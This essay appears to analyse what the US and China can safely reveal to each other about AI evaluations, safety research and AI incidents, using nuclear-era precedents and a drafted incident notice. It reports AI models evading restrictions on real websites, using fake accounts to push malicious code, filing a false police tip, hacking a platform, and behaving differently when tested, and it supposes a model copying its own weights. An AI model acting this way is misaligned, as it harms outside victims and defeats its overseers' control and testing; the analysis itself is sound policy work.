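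A second source of error is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently. This matters most in tests of what a model tends to do. In the British test, the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI examined them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the newer models had better training or had only noticed that they were being watched.

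If the developer and a government institute with access to the models can't settle that question, a rival reading their published results can't either. Evaluation awareness had already been the main point on which METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation and warns that it may be more common than the company believes.

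The number of runs matters too, because a state that reports "no incidents" without it has revealed very little. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, a tester who did five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even a model that behaved perfectly in all 43 runs could have a true failure rate of almost 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure how capable the best ones are. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant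 to AI research were getting harder to measure.

When their tests are saturated, developers fall back on weaker evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by February, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its models could not automate research. In its summary of that review, METR (2026) said the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was so small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests. A rival cannot repeat a survey of a competitor's staff the way it can repeat a benchmark when it has the model and the questions.

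### Low scores, high scores and silence

A rival has good reason to doubt a low score, because weak elicitation, evaluation awareness, too few runs and saturated benchmarks can all make a model look safer than it is. The rival also knows that a developer can easily fake a low score by trying less hard or training the model to fail, and that nobody outside can tell. If the rival's own best model breaks into 60% of the practice networks and the supposed leader reports 30%, the rival will probably suspect a trick and trust the leader's other statements less.

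Low scores can still reassure a rival when they fit what it already knows. METR thought its results for Mythos 5 were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. A foreign analyst who had seen the same trend in commercially available products could believe that and stop worrying about a sudden leap. But the reassurance is modest, because the results mostly confirm what the analyst expected.

High scores are easier to believe than low ones because a state that wants to look harmless would not invent them, though a state that wants to look strong might, much as Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet missile force. A rival that sees a believable high score on hacking learns that its networks are in danger and that the ability is within reach, so it may spend more on both defence and attack. A score also reveals the state's position in the race, and in the race models that knowledge can make a close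 contest more dangerous. The argument for publishing is that defenders, including those in the rival country, need the warning, and that the rival may react worse if it discovers the ability during an attack.

A threshold statement about one specific ability is probably the best of the four releases for a state that wants to calm a rival. The state should publish the threshold before the test, then report the number of attempts and roughly how close the model came, but keep the questions secret. If the model is internal, the rival still could not check the result unless it could run its own tests on the model without seeing the model itself.

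Such statements are also hard to stop making. If a state reports that five models in a row stayed below the threshold and says nothing about the sixth, its rival will assume that the sixth crossed it. The state would then have revealed the crossing without any context that might have made it less alarming, such as how it was controlling the model. Before it makes the first statement, the state needs to decide what it will say when a model crosses the threshold.

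## Safety practices: when sharing them also shares capability

A government can't explain how it controls a dangerous model without describing some of its safety practices. These seem like the easiest facts to share with a rival, because a catastrophic accident in either country could harm both. The United States followed this reasoning in the early 1960s, when it helped the Soviet Union put locks on its nuclear weapons.

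### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States first became interested in PALs because of worries about its weapons in Europe. In 1960 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the physicists Harold Agnew and John Foster to study the idea. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy PALs for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, summarises the fears behind the decision as an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

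A Soviet weapon fired without orders would have done as much damage as one fired on Moscow's command, so the United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) draws on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to describe how the Americans shared basic designs for these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), but kept sensitive information about the weapons themselves secret. They could do this because early PALs were simple enough to explain separately. A lock built deep into a warhead would be harder to describe without also describing the warhead.

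China did not get the same help. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a visit to China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s by Agnew, by then a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, since the treaty's ban on helping others build bombs applies to states without nuclear weapons, and China had tested one in 1964.

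Both sides used such visits to learn about more than safety. The Chinese asked Agnew many questions about the American weapons program, and he says he told them very little. He brought home rock samples from the test tunnels. Los Alamos wanted them because the type of rock affects an explosion's seismic signal. Three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis.

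The United States was more willing to teach China how to keep track of nuclear material. From 1984 it offered courses and long laboratory visits, and Hecker credits the scientists who took part with founding China's safeguards system. Measuring and recording plutonium helps a country notice a theft without teaching it to design a better bomb. But progress was slow. When Hecker first visited a nuclear institute in Beijing in 1994, he found its safety and security practices lax or non-existent, though he says they have since changed dramatically. He directed Los Alamos at the time and promoted the cooperation, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. American laboratories also helped Russia secure its weapons and materials after the Soviet Union collapsed.

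Even a simple lock on a nuclear weapon can affect military strength. President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with locks called permissive action links (PALs), so the locks removed an obstacle to deploying more weapons. Similarly, a safety technique can make an AI developer willing to release a model it would otherwise hold back.

### Which safety research rivals could share

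Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps the state sharing its knowledge. It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use. They rate four areas of research against these risks:

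| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

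Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. A government may still push for a standard that favours its own companies.

Verification means checking claims about a system, for instance how much compute a training run used. Rivals can agree in advance what to check, as the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting the resolution of the cameras on its flights. But developing a monitoring device for chips could require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a rival that helped build the device could insert a flaw and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

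Shared infrastructure includes computing clusters and testing software. A rival can also use a cluster built for safety research to train a dangerous model, though the other partners would be more likely to notice than if the rival used its own machines.

Sharing evaluation methods can also share capability, because a good tester has to know how to get the best performance from a model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" started as a prompting trick that improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also require specialist knowledge that a government would not want to pass on. Tests for false or biased answers avoid this problem.

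These ratings are expert judgements of the risks of cooperation and do not cover its benefits. They also apply to joint work, which is riskier than publication in one respect, because it can give a rival the chance to plant a backdoor. The four areas do not include training methods for alignment or tools for interpreting models, which are the kinds of safety research most likely to improve the model itself.

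### How an alignment method made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017 as a way to teach an AI system goals that people find hard to write down. People compare two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

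Probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce higher-scoring answers.

This procedure works the same way whether the people doing the comparing reward honesty and caution, working code, or persuasive propaganda. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For following instructions, a method from alignment research had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

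Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that post-training methods such as RLHF, their example of a valuable stolen idea, are usually cheap to apply. They warn that small teams can use them to strengthen models whose weights anyone can download. An alignment method given to one rival government could therefore also help groups that could never afford to pretrain a model. Another of their examples is a model trained to check solutions to mathematical problems. A developer could use it to catch mistakes, but also to improve results by picking the best of many attempts.

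A state that fears its rival will lose control of a powerful AI still has a reason to share alignment methods, as the Americans did with PALs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a method would cut the chance of a disastrous accident in the rival's program from 10% to 6% but shorten the state's lead by three months. Sharing is worthwhile if the state would give up more than 3 / 0.04 = 75 months of lead to prevent a disaster that was otherwise certain. A government that expects the accident to kill its own citizens would probably accept that trade.

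The calculation changes if the rival responds by deploying more powerful models sooner, as Kennedy resumed sending weapons to Europe once locks were on the way. If the accident risk then falls only to 9%, the figure rises to 300 months. The decision to share the method depends largely on whether the rival would use it to make its planned models safer or to justify building riskier ones, and the state that shares it can't control which.

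Such a method may also be hard to keep secret, because a rival's researchers may have read about it before a government recognises its value. RLHF was public for five years before OpenAI showed how much it could improve a language model. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have collaborated more often with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, according to data that Bucknall and colleagues cite.

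### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer-security researchers have long warned against "security by obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later told designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used".

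*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this tradition to AI. It argues that others may still find a hidden flaw, and that secrecy gives designers false confidence. Openness lets outsiders discover weaknesses and other designers learn from them. Openness still allows some delay in publishing. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the developer privately and publishes only after allowing time for repairs, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

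The paper acknowledges that attackers may need longer to break a well-built system if its design is secret. It also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing code helps only if people study it and developers fix any flaws promptly.

Quickly fixing a flaw in how an AI model behaves is harder than replacing an army's lost cipher key. The developer may have to retrain the model, and cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Coordinated disclosure also depends on everyone who learns of the flaw wanting it fixed, and a rival intelligence service might prefer to use it.

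Kerckhoffs's principle supports describing how a laboratory guards its weights, provided the defences don't depend on secrecy. It gives no reason to publish a valuable training method, because the principle applies only to the defences, and the method is one of the things they protect.

### Six kinds of safety practice

| Practice | Which fear does it answer? | Can the rival check it? | What could the rival do with it? | Would the rival learn it anyway? |
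|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance rules, including who can halt a run | Nobody is in control | It can read the rules, but not confirm that people obey them | Little, if they omit names and procedures for authenticating orders | Mostly, where companies publish them |
| Test protocols | The developer tests carelessly | It can try them on its own models | Little, if they omit ways to get more out of a model | Often, since much testing software is public |
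| Training methods for alignment | The model will disobey its developers | It can test the method, but not confirm that the state uses it | Build more useful models | Often, if researchers publish |
| Interpretability tools | The model has hidden aims | Only on models whose weights it has | Improve its own models or remove their safeguards | Often, for the same reason |
| Security measures | Someone else will steal the model | Not without access that could expose them | Plan a break-in | Only in part, through spying |
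| Known weaknesses of safeguards | None | Yes, by trying the attack | Misuse the model until the developer fixes it | Quite possibly, through its own tests |

Governance rules are the safest of these to share. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which revealed nothing about either country's technology. A rival can't check such a promise, so the promise offers only modest reassurance. A rule on halting training runs could be slightly more convincing if the state stopped all work at a visible data center in an announced drill, because outsiders might see the cooling fans slow down. The drill would show that somebody can stop a run, but not that they would in a crisis. The state should name the office responsible but not the officer, whom spies could bribe or blackmail. It should also keep secret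 how staff recognize a genuine order, so that a saboteur can't forge one and halt a run.

Test protocols can also be fairly safe to share if they cover matters such as how many attempts a model gets, who observes, and how testers record failures. The planned American-Chinese exchange on testing could begin with these. Some testing software is already public, including Inspect, which Britain's AI institute built, and Singapore's Moonshot.

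A government could share what an alignment training method achieved without revealing how to carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar arrangement inside a well-protected company, where one team gives another a sanitised summary of its results. A rival that received such a summary would learn that the method works, but could not use it to make its own models safer until it had rediscovered the details. If the purpose is to prevent an accident in the rival's program, a summary may therefore help too little to justify what it reveals.

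Interpretability tools examine the calculations inside a model. A rival can use them to look for hidden aims in its own models, which is a good reason to share them, and it can't use them to check the other state's models unless it also has their weights. But a tool that locates the internal signal behind a model's refusals also lets its user suppress that signal, and a tool that shows why a model fails may help its user make the model more capable. General interpretability research is probably worth sharing, but a government should first test whether a new tool can improve models or remove their safeguards.

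General standards for protecting AI systems are safer to share than any one laboratory's defences. Bucknall and colleagues say that a developer's specific measures must stay confidential, but that rivals could work together on cryptographic methods or ways for inspectors to confirm good security without seeing the model's weights. They point out that countries already share international standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own versions secure.

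Announcing even an overall level of protection can help a thief. RAND's framework has five security levels, matched to increasingly capable attackers. Level 3 adds meaningful protection against insiders and organised criminals, but only level 5 is designed to resist the most capable states. A government that announced level 3 would tell a major rival's spies that they could probably get in. If it announced level 5, with physically isolated laboratories and no remote work, the rival might wonder what was valuable enough to need such protection.

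Information about weaknesses in safeguards helps attackers the most. A phrase that gets past a model's refusals works for anyone who learns it, and revealing it does nothing to reassure a rival. Yet the rival's own models may have the same weakness, and criminals could exploit it there to cause harm in both countries. A state should normally fix its own systems first, then privately tell the rival the kind of flaw and the remedy, but not the working attack. If the state has no fix, the choice is harder, because an early warning could help the rival protect its models but would also show it where to look for a weakness in the state's own.

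## Telling a rival about an AI accident: the US-China channel of 2026

A private warning is useful only if the other side receives and believes it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

### From New York to Shenzhen

The two governments had discussed an AI dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May. China announced the dialogue as a result of the visit, but the United States made no similar announcement at the time, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

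Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives no specifics.

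Four days later Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with President Xi but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The White House nevertheless announced an agreement late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both texts, which are nearly identical. Each side promised a "bilateral communication channel" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The Americans wrote that the channel was for "SI incidents", using super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese wrote "AI incidents". China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), so the difference seems harmless, though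 the two sides will have to settle it when they jointly define an incident.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and he described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

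Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention the incident channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

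The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce, but neither government has announced a plan to complete the AI channel there. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides may start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust.

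### An agreement without a threshold

The governments have published very little about the channel beyond its existence. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private.

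EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could misread a technical accident as an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested adding designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. He thinks the two countries could do this without trusting each other, because they only have to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports his view and that of Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who doubts that the two sides will use the channel effectively and notes that it leaves out the private sector.

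Leaving out companies is a practical problem in the United States, because the government cannot pass on an accident it has not heard about. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. But these reports go to state offices, and California's definition is narrow. It covers, for example, deaths and injuries from a model its developer no longer controls, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. It would probably not cover a model that broke into a foreign company's website and hurt nobody.

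### Three earlier attempts

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war | "Immediately" | Not specified | Patchy |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country | "Forthwith" | A detailed list, including time, place, cause and expected spread | Weak when a state denies the accident |
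| US-China hotlines, since 1998 | Whenever either side wants to talk | None | Whatever the callers choose | Several calls refused or unanswered in crises |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | A "serious" incident, not publicly defined | None published | None published | None known |

The 1971 agreement, which also required notice of some missile tests, has an accident clause that obliges the state that owns the weapon to do everything it can to make it harmless. Another clause requires notice when warning systems detect unidentified objects. Both clauses apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, which each government judges for itself. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario running on an American warning computer looked like a large Soviet missile attack. The story reached the press, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught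 with a tremendous danger", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Washington thought the complaint was unjustified. Officials who know that an alarm was false may see no risk of war even when the other side, which knows less, does.

In October 1986 K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, caught fire off Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The warning gave away little, because the American navy operated all over that part of the Atlantic and would have found the submarine anyway.

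Gorbachev had been slower to disclose the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April, and the Soviet Union told foreign governments nothing until the evening of 28 April, about 68 hours later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The announcement would have met New York's 72-hour deadline for AI incidents if the clock had started at the explosion. A deadline written for a domestic regulator may therefore be far too long for a neighbouring country that has to decide whether to keep children indoors or, in the case of AI, whether it is under attack.

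Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and both the United States and China have joined it. It lists what a notice should contain and allows a state to report an "assumed" cause before it has established the real one. The state must then send updates as the emergency develops and respond promptly when an affected country asks for more information. Each member must also name a contact point. Notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, because the nuclear powers would not accept a requirement.

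Even these rules can't make a state admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to Russia, probably to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have failed in a different way, with Chinese officials unreachable or refusing calls during crises. The two presidents got a direct line in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang for about a week. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador spent hours unable to get his calls returned. The defence ministries opened their own link in 2008. In February 2023, on the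 day the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China's leaders may refuse a call because they have not agreed on what to say, or because answering would look like accepting an apology. A written notice avoids some of these problems, since an official can read it without replying. American and Soviet operators sent test messages over the Moscow-Washington hotline every hour, so they would have noticed a failure long before a crisis. An AI channel could easily do the same. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But responding to an AI accident at a private company requires a contact who can reach engineers, which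 a general probably can't do.

### What Anthropic reported in October

Accidents of the kind that such a channel might report have already happened. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

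In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable".

Other companies have had similar accidents. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

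All these victims were in the United States or friendly countries. If the police website had been in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have found false information arriving from an American AI company's servers. They would have had to decide whether an American agency was behind it two months before Anthropic could have told them otherwise.

### A notice, field by field

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model on a simulated network and has left internet access on by mistake. The model gets around a restriction, logs in to a real cargo-booking website run by a Chinese port, and makes 40 false bookings. The company discovers this two and a half days later and tells the US government, which notifies the Chinese government six hours after the discovery. The details are invented, but the model's behaviour resembles what Anthropic reported.

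| Field | Draft wording | What reassures | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 02:10 to 03:25 UTC. Discovered 5 November, 14:00 UTC. | China can look for the same activity in its own logs | How long the company took to notice |
| Systems affected | The port's booking website: 40 false bookings, references attached. We know of no other affected systems in China. | China can cancel the bookings and compare the list with what it finds | The way in, if the notice describes it |
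| Containment | The company stopped the test at 14:20 UTC on 5 November and cut internet access for all similar tests. | The activity has ended and should not recur | Little, unless the notice explains how the company monitors its models |
| Cause | Provisional: a model under test acted without instructions from any person. Internet access was on by mistake. | Nobody ordered an attack | Training methods or test tasks, if the explanation goes further |
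| Model identity | An unreleased model from a private American company, not operated by the government. | This was not a military system | That an unreleased model can do this |

The exact times are the most useful details for checking the notice. If China finds the 40 bookings in the port's logs between 02:10 and 03:25, and nothing else, the Americans have told the truth about something China can see. The time of discovery is more awkward to disclose, because it reveals that nobody noticed the intrusion for 60 hours. Leaving it out would hide little, since China knows when the notice arrived and can work out that discovery took at most 66 hours.

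The list of affected systems has to be specific enough for the port to repair the damage. Whether the Americans should also explain how the model got in depends on what it exploited. If it found a password that the port's contractor had posted online, telling China helps the port and does the United States no harm. If it discovered an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals also use, the explanation would give Chinese intelligence a way into those hospitals. The Americans should then fix the flaw first, or at least give China a temporary defence that does not reveal it. They should also limit the statement about other systems to those in China, because the same test might have reached an American agency's website, and a claim that nothing else was affected would then be false.

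Containment is usually the easiest field to share, because saying that a test has stopped reveals no methods. It becomes the most dangerous if the model has copied its own weights to an outside server. China would urgently need to know that the model was still running, but the server's address would tell Chinese intelligence where to find a frontier model's weights. Washington could send the model's known behaviour and the addresses to block, and withhold the copy's location until it had seized or deleted the copy. Some of those addresses might still lead to the copy. No wording solves this problem completely, and a government should decide in advance how long it would withhold the location.

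The most important statement about the cause is that no person gave an instruction. China can't confirm this from its logs, since an attack and an accident can look the same to the country receiving them. A longer explanation would be more persuasive but would also reveal more. If the company had been rewarding the model for breaking into networks, for example, a full account would describe a training method. Calling the cause provisional, as the 1986 convention allows, protects the sender, because an early explanation that turned out to be wrong would otherwise look like a lie.

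A company should normally name a model that is already on sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku 4.5, so that Chinese organisations using it can watch for the same behaviour. Naming an unreleased model would not help the port, and a code name or version number might help spies ask the right questions. Even from the anonymous wording, though, China learns that an American laboratory has a model that can get past a restriction and into a foreign company's website without being told to. The port's logs would have shown the break-in, but not that an AI did it alone. Learning this could prompt Beijing to spend more on its own hacking models.

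Such a report can be short. California's SB 53 asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The draft notice also covers the affected systems and containment because its reader may be a victim.

Washington should report an accident in stages. Within hours of discovery, it could send the times, the affected systems and a statement that nobody ordered the action. The cause and the full containment measures could follow within 72 hours, as in New York, and a final account within 15 days, as in California. These deadlines would all run from discovery, so they would not have helped in a case like Philadelphia, where the delay was in discovery itself.

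### Four objections

Notices do reveal weaknesses, as some officials will object, but the recipient usually doesn't need the most damaging details, and the victim can often reconstruct the rest. The United States also has a defensive interest in the exchange, because American companies and hospitals could be the next victims of a Chinese model. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could slow even this.

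A recipient could also use a notice as propaganda. Beijing might publish the port notice under a headline about an American AI attack, shortly before a United Nations vote on who should govern AI. The 1986 convention partly addresses this risk by letting states provide information in confidence. A state that broke the confidence would receive fewer notices afterwards, but it might accept that loss for the propaganda value. The United States has less to lose from such publicity than China, because its companies already publish embarrassing accidents. Chinese developers tend to publish less about safety, so a first Chinese notice would be bigger news, and China may be more reluctant to send one.

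The third objection, that a state could attack deliberately and blame a model, is harder to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese investigators trace an intrusion to an American laboratory and initially see a 20% chance that it was an accident. They expect the United States to report every accident and to send a false notice after 30% of deliberate attacks. Once a notice arrives, the chance of an accident is

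0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%

If they expect false notices after only 5% of attacks, it rises to 83%. The channel's value therefore depends on how much an attacker loses by sending a false notice. The loss is large for espionage, because a spy who reports the intrusion loses the access. It is smaller for sabotage, which the victim will notice anyway. For the same reason, a notice is more convincing if it arrives before the victim complains. Notices are also more convincing when the accidents hit random targets, such as a police tip line and a statistics website, than when three in a row hit suppliers to the Chinese navy.

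If the channel worked so well that China believed the United States reported every accident, China would treat any unreported intrusion as deliberate. If a laboratory then took two months to notice an accident, its government would look guilty for all that time. Washington should therefore say openly that it may not yet know about an accident it has not reported, and each side needs a way to ask the other about a suspected one. The 1971 agreement and the 1986 convention each provide for such requests. A Chinese official who could send the port's logs and ask "was this one of your models?" might get an answer within a day, because the company would know where to look.

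The fourth problem is embarrassment, which delayed the news of Chernobyl. The ruthenium case suggests that 31 years of treaty obligations did not solve it. The best remedy is to make notices routine. If the two governments exchanged a short report every month, even when incidents were trivial or there were none, sending one would no longer be an admission of failure. Officials would also get practice with minor cases. Real warnings could get lost among dozens of reports about spam, so urgent notices would need their own category.

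### Which accidents are worth reporting

The case for a notice is much stronger when the accident has crossed the border.

| Question | A model acts on systems in the rival's country | A model misbehaves only inside its own laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Which fear does it answer? | That the accident was an attack | That the state hides its failures |
| Can the rival check it? | The times and effects, but not the intent | Hardly at all |
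| What could the rival do with it? | Look for gaps in monitoring, or publish it as propaganda | The same, and also learn what an internal model can do |
| Would the rival learn it anyway? | Usually, from its own logs | Only from a leak, a spy or the company |

A notice about an accident inside a laboratory may even increase fear, because a rival that worries about American companies losing control of their models would learn that one just had. The rival might still prefer to know, particularly if its own laboratories use similar training methods and could avoid the same failure. But the sender gives away more, and the rival has no logs of its own to check the account against.

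Washington and Beijing could therefore begin by telling each other only about cases in which an AI model, without a person's instruction, gains access to or changes a system in the other country. They would not have to agree on what superintelligence means or how much harm is serious. This threshold would have covered the port and excluded most of what Anthropic reported in October. The United States would also have to require its companies to tell the federal government about such cases quickly, which no state law requires.

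## Totals, ranges and sealed records: disclosing less than the full data

A state that reports an accident can protect its secrets by leaving fields out of the notice. It can also protect a number by publishing a less precise version. American officials debated for decades whether to do this with the size of the US nuclear stockpile.

### 5,113 warheads

On 3 May 2010 the Pentagon announced that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in September 2009. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, as Miles (2010) noted in *Officials declassify nuclear stockpile details to promote transparency*. Before the announcement, the government had published totals only up to 1961. The Energy Department had proposed releasing the current size as early as 1992, but the Defense Department blocked it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), which campaigns for nuclear openness.

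One fear was that people could divide the government's published plutonium figures by the number of warheads to find the average amount per weapon. That would help a would-be bomb maker judge how little plutonium is enough. The Week's *Counting up the nukes* reports that some intelligence officials raised a similar objection about terrorists. The administration replied that several websites already gave an average of about 8.8 pounds, or 4 kilograms.

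Dividing the published plutonium total by the number of warheads also doesn't show how much each warhead contains. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) gives a single figure, 67.7 tonnes in 2009, for plutonium in military hands and at Pantex, the Texas plant that takes warheads apart. Dividing that by 5,113 warheads gives 13.2 kilograms each, more than three times the 4 kilograms given on the websites, because the total also includes retired warheads and plutonium cores in storage. If 4 kilograms is right, the 5,113 warheads contained only about 20 tonnes.

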